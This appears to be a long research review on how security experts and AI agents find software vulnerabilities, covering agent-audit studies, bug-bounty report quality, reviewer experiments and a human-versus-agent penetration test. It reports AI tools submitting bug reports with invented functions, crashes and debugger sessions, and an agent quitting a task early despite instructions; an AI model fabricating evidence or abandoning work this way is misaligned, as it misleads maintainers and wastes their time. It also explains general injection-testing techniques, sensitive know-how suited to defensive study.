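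The researchers tested the ranking on a separate set of 108 known vulnerabilities from 19 projects. On average, the highest-ranked 22 percent of functions included 63 percent of those that developers later changed to fix the flaw. The same number of randomly chosen functions included 21 percent, and the most complex functions included 31 percent. Ranking by the two code patterns alone captured 61 percent, so the detailed labels added little to the ranking. However, the researchers had found those patterns by studying the labeled cases.

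Next, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 audited each project once with both guides and once without them. Kawakoya and colleagues used three AI models to judge whether the agent's findings matched the real flaws, then averaged the verdicts.

| Result for the 108 vulnerabilities | Without guides | With guides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reported a flaw in the right function | 22 | 35 |
| Finding was the real flaw or a related one with the same mechanism | 15.7 | 21.3 |
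| Finding was the real flaw | 11.7 | 13.3 |

With the guides, the agent reached the right function more often but was hardly better at finding the actual flaw. Each version ran only once, so a difference of one or two flaws could easily be chance. Kawakoya and colleagues consider the middle row the most relevant for auditors, because a related finding could lead a person to the real flaw. That is plausible, but they did not test it with people.

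The benefit of the guides also depended on file and project size. In files of 1,500 to 4,999 lines, the number of real or related findings rose from 6 to 12 out of 40 with the guides. The guides didn't help in projects with more than 5,000 source files or in files of 5,000 lines or more. With or without them, the agent typically read between 12 and 17 files, regardless of project size.

The guides sometimes worsened the agent's performance on the largest files. It opened the right file for 8 of 21 flaws with the guides and for 14 without them. It also tended to stop early, despite instructions to continue, with about a third of its working memory unused. Kawakoya and colleagues mainly blame the fixed form for reporting the 13 patterns, which seems to have led the agent to treat the task as finished. When they gave the agent the right files and only the list of patterns, the list helped with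 the largest files.

They also think the catalog changed what the agent paid attention to but added nothing to the model's knowledge, because the model had almost certainly learned about these public bugs in training. A human beginner would lack much of this background, and so might learn more from the catalog or be less able to apply it.

*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 published skills, which are instructions for AI agents. They were chosen from 12,402 to cover different ways of looking for vulnerabilities. Claude Code used each skill with four AI models on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for a total of 14,800 runs. The agent was told which files contained the flaw but could not go online or see the fix.

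The agent found the right function in 24.4 percent of runs, but it also identified the right statement and type of flaw in only 11.1 percent of runs. This full success rate ranged from 3 to 15.75 percent across skills and from 5.5 to 20.2 percent across models. Xue and colleagues compared the skills with each other but not with an agent that had none, so these results don't show whether the average skill helps.

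The type of flaw made a larger difference. Runs were fully correct for 39.5 percent of cases in which the kernel wrote outside a block of memory, and for fewer than 5 percent of cases involving locking, which stops two tasks from changing the same data at once. An auditor can often spot a bad write by comparing a length with the size of a block a few lines away. To find a locking flaw, the auditor has to work out how two distant pieces of code behave when they run at the same time. A catalog can remind auditors to do this, but they still have to do the reasoning themselves.

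Several of the better skills included instructions for the agent to collect many suspicions and then verify each one. The weaker ones more often started with a narrow search, such as for a fixed list of dangerous functions. Xue and colleagues noticed this difference when they read the skills after seeing the scores, so it is a reasonable but untested hypothesis that the broader approach works better.

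They then tried to improve the five best skills. An AI model studied the cases each skill had missed, rewrote the instructions and tested them again, for up to ten rounds. On 100 new kernel flaws, the original versions were fully correct in 6.05 percent of runs and the rewritten ones in 11.2 percent. Of the 20 combinations of skill and model, 15 improved, two stayed the same and three got worse. Both sets of runs used the same models and flaws, so this is good evidence that the wording of guidance matters.

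More rewriting did not always help. After its seventh round of rewriting, one skill solved five cases it had previously missed but failed on nine it had solved before. Two of the five skills performed best after a single revision. Experts who add a checklist rule after every missed bug may have a similar problem, because each new rule leaves the reader less attention for the others.

Xue and colleagues also sorted the failures by whether the instructions were poor or the agent carried them out badly. On the new flaws, poor instructions caused 8.67 percent of failures with the original skills and 0.06 percent with the rewritten ones, but total failures fell only from 1,879 to 1,776 out of 2,000 runs. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model assigned the causes, and people who checked a sample from the earlier experiment agreed with it about four times in five.

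Together, the two studies suggest that a written catalog can convey some of an expert's knowledge of where to look and what to suspect. It helps much less with connecting pieces of evidence and recognizing the flaw. Stronger models did better with the same skills, and a more experienced person would probably also get more out of the same checklist.

### Do catalogs keep testers looking for the same bugs?

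A catalog contains only bugs that somebody has found, so a tester who follows it may keep finding the same kinds and take this as proof that the catalog works. Happe and Cito's concern about survivorship bias applies to written lists as much as to personal habits. Kawakoya and colleagues found a hint of this when they tested their guide to locations on nine flaws of types it was not designed for. The agent reached the right file for five flaws without the guide and four with it. Nine cases are very few, but the guide showed no sign of helping with unfamiliar flaws.

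Shared reading can make many testers look in the same places. Google's researchers believe that different people now find the same vulnerability more often, partly because they read the same published research and get similar ideas from it. As a result, bounty hunters file more duplicate reports and earn less.

One reply from practitioners is that familiar bugs are easy to find. According to shmulc, the easiest is "the one next to a bug somebody already found". Attackers know this too, so a tester who ignored variants of known bugs would leave them some of their easiest targets. Stone wants defenders to remove these variants so that attackers need both a new flaw and a new method. Google welcomes duplicate discoveries because a researcher who reports a bug may unknowingly disable an attack that someone is already using.

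These are good reasons to search for familiar bugs first, but not to search only for them. Trail of Bits tells agents not to use its variant-hunting skill for initial discovery, and the web testers in Happe and Cito's study followed their checklists but also explored. Exploration may also be somewhat biased toward familiar bugs, because the testers said their intuition came from experience, including earlier tests and contests.

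The testers also watched for anything that did not match their expectations of the program, such as "a database that throws an error when you enter a '". Entering a quotation mark is a standard test for injection, but a surprising response can also reveal a problem the tester was not looking for. If the total price at the online shop drops by three euros when a customer changes their delivery address, a tester can see that this needs explaining even if they have never read about such a bug.

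## Testing a suspicion and proving a flaw

If an order gets three euros cheaper when a customer changes the delivery address, the shop may charge less for delivery there. A tester has to rule out explanations like this before treating the price drop as a flaw. They could switch back and forth between two addresses to see whether the price returns to its old level or keeps falling. If it keeps falling, a customer could repeat the change until the order is free.

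### Small experiments

Votipka and colleagues call this work focused experimentation, the last phase of their three-phase model. A reverse engineer turns a suspicion into a testable question, changes the program's input or environment, and watches what happens. The sixteen participants ran these tests in several ways.

| Method | Participants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code under chosen conditions | 13 | See whether the program behaves as expected |
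| Use a debugger | 12 | Pause the program and inspect its memory |
| Rewrite part of the code | 8 | Check whether the new version gives the same output |
| Use monitors, such as network or file monitors | 8 | See what the program sends or changes |
| Change values in the program's environment | 7 | Make the program take a certain route |
| Alter inputs by hand | 6 | See which change affects the behavior |
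| Alter the program itself | 5 | Switch off a check |
| Find a public version of the same algorithm | 5 | Compare the two outputs |
| Fuzz automatically | 1 | Try many inputs on a part already understood |

One participant suspected that a program would reach a potentially vulnerable part of its code only if it received two input files with a particular string in the first line. She ran the program in a debugger with such files and looked at the memory when it reached that code. If the program had stopped earlier, she would have learned that her guess about the files was wrong or incomplete.

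Choosing inputs by hand is slow, but the results are easy to interpret. If a tester changes one number and the program behaves differently, they know that change caused it. The only participant who automated his fuzzing did so late, once he had "a good feel for the inputs". He then altered the program so he could send fuzzed inputs straight to the parts he cared about.

Comparing two versions of the same code disproves a guess more reliably than it confirms one. In the Blowfish comparison, which used a file of zeros, different outputs would have shown that the malware's author had changed the algorithm. Identical outputs are weaker evidence that the algorithm was unchanged, because a change might affect only certain files.

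Two participants worked out by hand which values a variable could have after passing through several functions. One did this in her head when she could. If there were 10 or 100 possibilities and she really needed the answer, she used a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions.

Disabling a check in a program is a quick way to see what the code behind it does. One malware analyst, for example, changed a program so that its check for a debugger always returned "no". But if a program crashes after a tester disables a check, the crash doesn't yet prove a vulnerability, because an attacker usually can't edit the program on someone else's server. The tester still has to cause the same crash in the unaltered program, using only input that an attacker could send.

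### Switching between reading and running code

Participants mostly read code during the overview and scanning phases and ran it during experiments. Static analysis can show every path through a function, but it may be hard to tell which one the program will take. Running the program shows which path it took with the input tested, but not what it would do with other input.

Switching between static and dynamic analysis takes extra work because the two usually happen in separate tools. Fourteen participants had to carry details such as instructions and memory contents from one tool to the other by hand. Four kept both tools open side by side. One of them stepped through the main function in a debugger while following the same instructions in a disassembler. At each branch, he looked at the possible paths in the disassembler, chose one, and used the debugger to set the conditions that would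 make the program take it.

Another participant found the switch "a little daunting" and stayed in the environment he had already set up. Testers may therefore use the tool they already have open even when another would answer their question more clearly. All sixteen participants preferred tools that connected results to specific lines of code. Fifteen listed a program's strings inside a disassembler, where a few clicks lead to the code that uses each string, and nobody used the standard command that prints them as a plain list. These sessions took place in 2018 and early 2019, so current tools may make the switch easier.

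### Interpreting ambiguous results

Penetration testers who attack a website from outside usually can't pause the server and inspect its memory, so they have to judge from its replies, which often have several possible explanations. Happe and Cito describe a case where a tester adds something malicious to a valid request and gets an error. The error may mean that the tester has found a vulnerability, that a filter worked correctly, or that the application has a fault nobody can exploit. The tester's interpretation determines what they try next, so a wrong guess can waste hours or end a promising search.

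Testers usually choose between explanations by comparing the reply with what each one predicts. Suppose a tester types a nonsense word followed by a quotation mark into the shop's search box and gets an error. In SQL, a language many databases use, a single quotation mark ends a piece of text, while two in a row stand for an ordinary quotation mark within the text. Three searches are enough to tell three likely explanations apart.

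| Search | If the input reaches the database as a command | If a filter rejects quotation marks | If the page fails whenever it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | No results | No results | Error |
| The word and one quotation mark | Error | Error | Error |
| The word and two quotation marks | No results | Error | Error |

Only the first explanation would be an injection flaw. The tester would still need to show that an attacker can exploit it, such as by reading data that the search page should not return.

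In time-based blind SQL injection, the tester tries to make the database wait, because a delayed reply is the only sign that the command ran. Happe and Cito note that response times can vary too much to confirm the flaw. If the tester asks for a five-second wait but one in ten ordinary replies takes that long anyway, a single slow reply means little. Three slow replies in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,000 attempts if the delays were independent. But a busy server can slow down several requests together, so the tester should alternate requests with and without the wait command.

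A successful reply can be unclear if the tester can't tell whose data it contains. The tester can avoid this by putting a different made-up street name in each test account before starting. If the first account's street appears while the tester is logged in to the second, the data belongs to the first account. The tester still needs to know whether the second user was allowed to see it.

Interviewees rarely asked clients about doubtful cases, but they did when a wrong assumption could spoil many later tests, such as before limiting their attacks to one brand of database.

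A failed attack is also ambiguous. If the shop rejects one malicious file name, its filter may block the whole class of attack or only that spelling. A tester with a week can try only a few variations, so "we found no flaw here" means just that those attempts failed.

### What testers leave to tools

All of Happe and Cito's interviewees used ready-made tools, but only three wrote any of their own. They preferred small tools that each did one job, such as gobuster, which looks for unlisted pages on a website, and sqlmap, which tests for SQL injection. Every web tester used Burp Suite, which sits between the browser and the website and lets the tester inspect, change and resend requests. It suits manual experiments because the tester can change one part of a request and keep the rest the same.

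Testers also adjusted their tools as they learned more. If a website had no database, they dropped the injection tests, and if they knew which database it used, they sent only commands that work on that database. This saves time, but a wrong guess about the database can make a tool miss a flaw.

Interviewees distrusted products that promised to do everything. One joked about wanting a button so that "magically I get a finished pen-test report". No tool covered a whole area, and the time needed to set one up could outweigh the benefit in a short assignment. Testers also avoided automated attacks that might alert the defenders during a covert test or disturb equipment in a power plant.

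The testers still used fully automated scanners to guarantee a minimum standard. One tester said that web tests could be monotonous and that motivation dropped after three or four days. A scanner checks every page the same way, so it can catch simple mistakes that a bored person would overlook.

Seven hackers in Votipka's 2018 interview study worked by hand because companies already ran the automated tools. This makes sense when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, since someone has probably already found any bug that a common scanner can detect. But the easy bugs would still be there if a company never ran the scanner or ignored its warnings.

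The testers' doubts about full automation predate AI agents, so they are weak evidence about current tools, but their reasoning about competition still seems to apply. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) lists duplicates as a problem that arises when several people run the same AI tools on the same code.

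### From experiment to proof of concept

Once an experiment has convinced the tester, a proof of concept has to convince someone else. It should start with only the access an attacker would have, include every step, and end with a visible violation of an invariant. A tester can prove the shop's invoice flaw without opening a stranger's invoice by creating two accounts and using one to open the other's invoice.

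A proof of concept shows that something happens, but it does not explain the cause. Developers may then block only the demonstrated attack and leave the underlying flaw, as they did in the win32k case. If the shop responded to the refund flaw by blocking a second refund of the same amount, a customer could still claim 60 euros and then 50. A good report therefore also states the suspected cause, and a careful tester tries variations of the demonstration after the fix.

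The testers Happe and Cito interviewed disliked reporting flaws to software makers, apparently because most past replies had wasted their time. Some suppliers of industrial control systems seemed to resist such reports altogether. These accounts come only from the testers, and suppliers might remember the exchanges differently.

Developers had reasons to be skeptical of vulnerability reports even before AI-written ones became common. Six years into curl's bug bounty, Stenberg counted 520 reports, of which 78 described real vulnerabilities and 104 described ordinary bugs. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", or worthless AI-produced reports. The other 327, more than 60 percent, were invalid for other reasons.

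### False reports written with AI

By mid-2025, about 20 percent of the reports to curl's bug bounty were AI slop and only about 5 percent were valid, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, curl's developers had to check about twenty reports for each real vulnerability, compared with about seven over the bounty's first six years. They ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

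Stenberg's slides analyze a false report that attributed a flaw to a function that did not exist. The report also described a crash that did not happen and included an invented debugger session, with values for the processor's registers. A developer who judged the report by its detail might have believed it.

Ding and colleagues point out that a clearly written report used to be a useful sign of careful work, but AI tools have made that sign much less reliable. They also warn that AI agents can misread or invent the output of other tools, so a pasted log can't replace a test that the developers can run themselves. It helps to run the test on the current version, because many projects fix flaws without announcing them, and an AI model that learned about such a fix in training may present the old flaw as new.

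Some AI-generated reports to Google's open-source bounty were wrong about how to trigger a flaw, and others described bugs with little effect on security (*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, CSO Online, 2026). Google therefore began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software. That was evidently not enough, and on October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the program, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

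Other organizations had similar trouble. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, notes that HackerOne, another bounty platform, also suspended some channels for vulnerability reports.

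At curl, however, the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that false AI reports had not been a problem since March. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, almost all of them showed signs of AI use, and 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities. In October, the share of AI slop was still low. Better AI tools probably helped, but curl had also stopped paying for reports, which removed a reason to send in guesses. We can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed.

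Google's experience may differ from curl's partly because the two classify reports differently. About 85 percent of the new reports do not describe a vulnerability, but Stenberg still calls the new reports high-quality because many of that 85 percent identify a real bug. Google may well count a report of a bug that isn't a vulnerability as invalid.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Once most reports describe real behavior, developers spend their time deciding whether it matters. Stenberg considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the project's check of 45 AI findings. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The share of vulnerabilities was somewhat lower than in the other reports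 curl received in 2026, and the share of ordinary bugs was much higher.

Expert involvement does not necessarily make a much higher share of reported issues turn out to be vulnerabilities. A security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, discussed the list about a week later, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

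A proof of concept alone can't always show whether a flaw is harmful. Suppose a tester shows that a customer can make a shop's page display a price of zero. If the price changes only on that customer's screen and the shop still charges the full amount, the demonstration works but nobody loses anything. To judge the harm, the tester has to know what the shop does with the price afterwards.

Assessing a report takes longer than producing it. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer, although the fix is usually quick. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he says curl was receiving more than one report a day on average by May 2026.

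Stenberg's slides also include an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, which the company prices at $128,000. In curl's experience, a plausible false alarm takes far longer than half an hour to review, though an obvious one may take less.

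Even people who know the program well can be unsure whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, wrote that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was "just a bug".

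## How reliably experts find the flaws that are there

A confirmed report shows that a tester found one flaw, but not how many others the tester missed. To measure that, researchers give people code with known flaws and count how many each person finds. Most participants have been software developers, so the results are only an indirect guide to how well specialists do.

### Reviews of code with known flaws

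Researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of common types. None found all seven, and reviewers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers probably differed partly in how readily they called something a flaw.

How reliably reviewers find a flaw can depend heavily on its type. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. One version pasted an employee number straight into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense. The researchers did not mention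 security until after the first review, when they told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

| Planted flaw | People | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked negative number | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Both flaws come from a missing check on input, and neither is hard to fix. But SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognizable pattern in the code, and many participants said they had found it because it was common or they had seen it before. To find the other flaw, they had to think of an attack themselves. Participants were about three times as likely to find SQL injection (65 percent compared with 21 percent). Braz and colleagues call it seven times as likely because they compare odds rather than proportions.

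The warning helped some people, so part of the problem was that they had not been thinking about security. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly by giving 150 reviewers code with two flaws. The code revealed sensitive data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm.

| Instructions | People | Found the data leak | Found the use of MD5 |
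|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Nobody in the group without security instructions found both flaws. Its members found 8 of a possible 66 (12 percent), while the other three groups found 127 of 234 (54 percent). A single sentence of instruction therefore made a large difference, and adding a checklist made no significant further difference. Even so, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist thought it had helped, so reviewers may be poor judges of how well their tools work.

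Developers often review code without this prompt. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not immediately mention security when describing how they review code. Some leave security to others, such as a participant in the 2022 experiment who missed the MD5 flaw partly because they assumed there would be "some separate security assessment".

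Penetration testers and auditors are always looking for security flaws, so the groups with security instructions are closer to their situation. These groups still missed almost half of the flaws in a short piece of code. Specialists would probably do better, especially with MD5, because many who missed it said they lacked the necessary knowledge. But a real program is much longer, and nobody tells the tester that it contains a flaw. People who volunteer for such an experiment and finish it may also be more careful than average, and only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment completed it.

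### When experience helps

Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment by Braz and colleagues. In the 2021 experiment, people did better if they reviewed code often or thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own code. Practice at the task seems to matter more than time in the profession.

Experience made a larger difference among smart-contract developers. In *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*, Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave 29 developers 25 minutes to review a contract with two planted flaws, using any tool or website they wanted. The ten with less than a year of smart-contract experience found 15 percent of the flaws, and the nineteen with two to five years found 55 percent. Experience with this kind of program and its typical flaws may have been more useful here than general work experience. The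 groups were small, though, and the experienced developers also used more security tools.

| Planted flaw | What goes wrong | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | The contract calls another program before it has updated its own records, so that program can call back and withdraw money again | 53% |
| Improper access control | Anyone can run a function meant only for the owner | 43% |
| Unchecked call | The contract continues as if a failed operation had succeeded | 40% |
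| Integer overflow | A number becomes too large for its storage space and wraps around, perhaps to zero | 29% |

Thirteen developers found neither flaw, eight found one and eight found both. If they had all been equally skilled, only about five would be expected to find both at these detection rates, which suggests that they differed in ability. Six of the eight who found both had formal training in smart contracts, while ten of the thirteen who found neither had learned informally, for example from videos and web searches. The training may not have caused the difference, because people who seek out courses may already be more interested in security.

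Two participants had access to the same information, but only one recognized the contract's reentrancy flaw. The participant who missed it had searched for "reentrancy" and compared the contract with a widely used reference version, but still concluded, "I don't see anything major." The other noticed the flaw while reading the withdrawal function, then used a static-analysis tool to confirm it.

### How little two searches overlap

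Experts testing the same system can find very different flaws, so a second expert may find some that the first missed. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to attack a university's live computer network and asked each to spend at least ten hours on it. Together the ten found 49 distinct flaws, but no individual found more than 13. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, while most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

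The small overlap shows how much the result of a short test depends on who does the testing. It doesn't mean that nine people examined a flaw and failed to recognize it, because the network had about 8,000 machines and testers could easily have spent their time on different ones.

Two methods can also find different flaws in a program small enough to read in full. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of the same community website, each written by a different professional team in 30 hours. Finifter reviewed the code of all nine using Weissman's flaw hypothesis method, at the pace he thought necessary. The researchers then ran Burp Suite's automated scanner on the websites and checked its results by hand.

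The reviewer found 71 flaws and the scanner found 39, but they had only 19 in common. The reviewer was better at finding ways around logins and access rules. The scanner found more SQL injection flaws and more places where the website would send an attacker's script straight back to a visitor's browser.

Finifter and Wagner examined the 20 flaws that only the scanner had found. In eight cases, the reviewer had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so he had the necessary knowledge but overlooked this instance. Another eight were in ready-made framework code that he had not read. He had found nothing similar to the last four, so he may have lacked the skill or knowledge to spot them. A scanner can catch oversights, and a wider scope would cover the framework code, but a gap in knowledge calls for a different reviewer or more training.

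### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and then see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two reviewers each find 12 flaws in the online shop's program, and 7 flaws are on both lists. Together they have found 17. The second reviewer found 7 of the first reviewer's 12 flaws, or 58 percent. If the second reviewer finds 58 percent of all flaws, and that comes to 12 flaws, the program must contain about 21. In general, if the reviewers find n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> flaws and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

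N = (n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub>) / m

Here, N = (12 × 12) / 7, or about 21, so only about four flaws seem to remain.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning the second reviewer is no more likely to find a flaw the first reviewer found than any other flaw. That is rarely true, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the shop's program actually contains 10 obvious flaws and 40 subtle ones, and each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 10 percent chance of finding each subtle one.

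| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Found by each reviewer, on average | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by both, on average | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The reviewers' lists would look like those in the first example, with 12 flaws each and about 7 in common. The client would again conclude that about four flaws remained, when the true number is about 33. The lists overlap mostly because both reviewers found the obvious flaws, so the client can infer little from the overlap about the subtle ones. Any flaws that neither reviewer could have found, such as those exposed only by a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet, would not affect the estimate.

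The estimate can also be too high if the two searches are good at finding different kinds of flaw, because they will then overlap less than independent searches would. This probably affects any estimate from Finifter and Wagner's data, because the reviewer skipped the framework code and the scanner could not detect some kinds of flaw that he found.

Their figures give an estimated total of (71 × 39) / 19, or about 146 flaws, of which the two searches found 91. But 18 of the 19 shared flaws were in a single program, whose developers had left out a standard protection throughout. Without that program, the reviewer found 41 flaws and the scanner found 18, with only one in common. The estimate for the other eight programs is then (41 × 18) / 1, or 738 flaws, an implausible number for such small websites. An estimate that depends so heavily on one program is too unstable to use, although the small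 overlap is still a good reason to suspect that some flaws remained.

### What professional audits leave unknown

Paid audits provide evidence about specialists at work, but they don't come with a list of the flaws that were there to find. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 23 smart-contract audits by Trail of Bits, where three of the four researchers worked.

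| | Range | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in person-weeks | 1–12 | 6 | 4 |
| Findings per audit | 2–22 | about 10 | 10 |

The auditors reported 246 findings, a little under two per person-week. The largest group, 36 percent, involved inadequate checks on input. Twenty-seven findings were both severe and easy to exploit, and 11 of the 23 audits produced at least three severe findings, however hard they were to exploit.

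Auditors found most of these flaws by hand. They used automated tools in all but two audits, but credited a tool with only four findings in their reports. As far as Groce and colleagues could tell, manual work alone revealed all 27 of the severe, easily exploited flaws. They estimated that a skilled person with good tools could have produced slightly more than half of the findings, including 21 of those 27. This estimate favors the tools, because it is easier to think of a test for a flaw that has already been described. But the tools also had little chance to reveal flaws that the auditors missed, because auditors typically used the fuzzer and a similar tool to check only a few chosen properties.

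The audits show that specialists can find serious flaws in code that others have already tested, but not what share of the flaws they find. An auditor who reports ten flaws may have found ten of eleven or ten of a hundred. An audit may report only two flaws because the code was excellent, the audit was short, or the auditors performed worse than usual.

The number of findings is also a poor measure of the code's quality. The auditors reported nine and four findings, both below the average, for two clients that appeared to have written no unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. One would expect code without such tests to be worse than average.

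Groce and colleagues suspect that the audits missed some flaws. In other software, fuzzers have found many bugs that human readers were unlikely to notice, and the tools for smart contracts were still immature when most of these audits were done. A second team could test this by auditing the same contracts without seeing the first report. Any new flaw it found would be one that the first team had missed, though the overlap between the two teams' findings would not give a reliable estimate of the total number of flaws.

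### First impressions and misleading context

Experts may also miss a flaw because they settle on an explanation too early. Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean staying too close to the first information one receives. In a classic experiment, people who had seen the random number 65 estimated on average that African countries made up 45 percent of United Nations members, while those who had seen 10 estimated 25 percent. Similarly, a tester who first attributes a price drop at the online shop to a delivery discount might be slow to consider other explanations.

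In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, the code also contained an ordinary bug. Eight participants said they missed the negative-number flaw because they mistook this bug for the vulnerability. Having found something that fitted the warning, they had less reason to keep looking. But they were developers, and some may not have known what counts as a vulnerability. The experiment doesn't show how often experienced testers make this mistake.

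AI models are easier to test for such effects, because a researcher can show a model the same code many times and change only the surrounding text. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues did this with eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026). They used real vulnerable functions in several programming languages. For C and C++, they also used 435 harmless counterparts, so they could count false alarms.

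| Effect | Reassuring text | Alarming text | Average change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (how someone presents the task) | Recognizing safe code prevents delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a security breach | 33.2% |
| Anchoring | An automated analysis marked this code safe | An automated analysis marked this code vulnerable | 23.5% |
| Halo effect (judging work by its author's reputation) | A principal security engineer wrote this code | A newly hired junior developer wrote this code | 18.4% |

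The last column shows the average size of the gap between the two texts, relative to the number of flaws the model detected with a neutral prompt. The researchers also tried a second wording for each effect. Of the 144 gaps they measured, 133 were statistically significant.

The alarming texts did not make the models better at recognizing flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions, and 32 points more of the harmless ones, when it read that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it read that the code was safe. Across all models, detections and false alarms rose and fell together, by almost the same amount. Similarly, the 30 hired developers tended to report real and false flaws together.

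Some models reacted in the opposite way a person would be expected to. GPT 5.2 detected fewer flaws when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. It detected more when told that a security expert had written the code, but often for the wrong reasons. In nine cases, it changed a mistaken "safe" verdict to "vulnerable" after reading about the expert. It identified the real flaw in only two of those cases, and in five the problem it described was clearly wrong.

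The author's reputation affected the models more when finding a flaw required reasoning about how the program behaves, such as whether it might use memory after releasing it. It changed detection of these flaws by 17 points on average, compared with 9 points for flaws that have a recognizable pattern. This fits the results from human reviewers, who did much better with a flaw they could recognize by its pattern.

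So AI detectors are susceptible to some of the same influences as people, though not always in the same way. It is unclear which are more susceptible, because Shahriar and colleagues did not give people the same task. The models also worked under artificial limits, since each was given only a fragment of code, couldn't run it, and had ten words to explain its answer. On a test set where half the functions were vulnerable, only about half of the models' warnings were correct, which is no better than guessing. An agent that has to demonstrate a flaw before reporting it could discard many of those false alarms.

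### People and AI agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents on the same university network as the ten professionals. They built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor assigns work to other agents and a component checks their findings before submission. They tested one version of ARTEMIS that used only GPT-5 and another that combined models from several companies. They scored each finding by its severity and technical difficulty, and gave less credit for flaws that a participant had confirmed but not exploited.

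| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest-scoring person | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third by number of valid reports, behind two people who had 13 each. The software around the model also affected the score. When both ran on GPT-5, ARTEMIS outscored five people and Codex outscored only two, partly because Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes.

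Each side missed flaws that the other found. Eight of the ten people found they could take control of Windows machines through a remote administration web page. ARTEMIS had trouble using graphical pages, so it looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. It also missed a way to send forged email through the university's mail server, an SQL injection flaw on a login page, and a page that stored an attacker's script and ran it in other users' browsers.

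When Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about these four flaws, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was noticing that something might be wrong, because it could carry out the attacks once it knew what to look for. This is plausible, but with a strong hint the agent also knows where to spend its time. Stronger hints did not consistently improve its success, so chance probably played a part.

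All ten human testers missed a flaw in an old server because their browsers would not open its management page, which used outdated encryption. Six of them had found the same flaw in a newer server. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited the flaw in the old server with a command-line tool set to ignore the security warning. Human testers also lost track of leads. One of the best noted a vulnerable directory server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS assigned another agent to each promising target right away.

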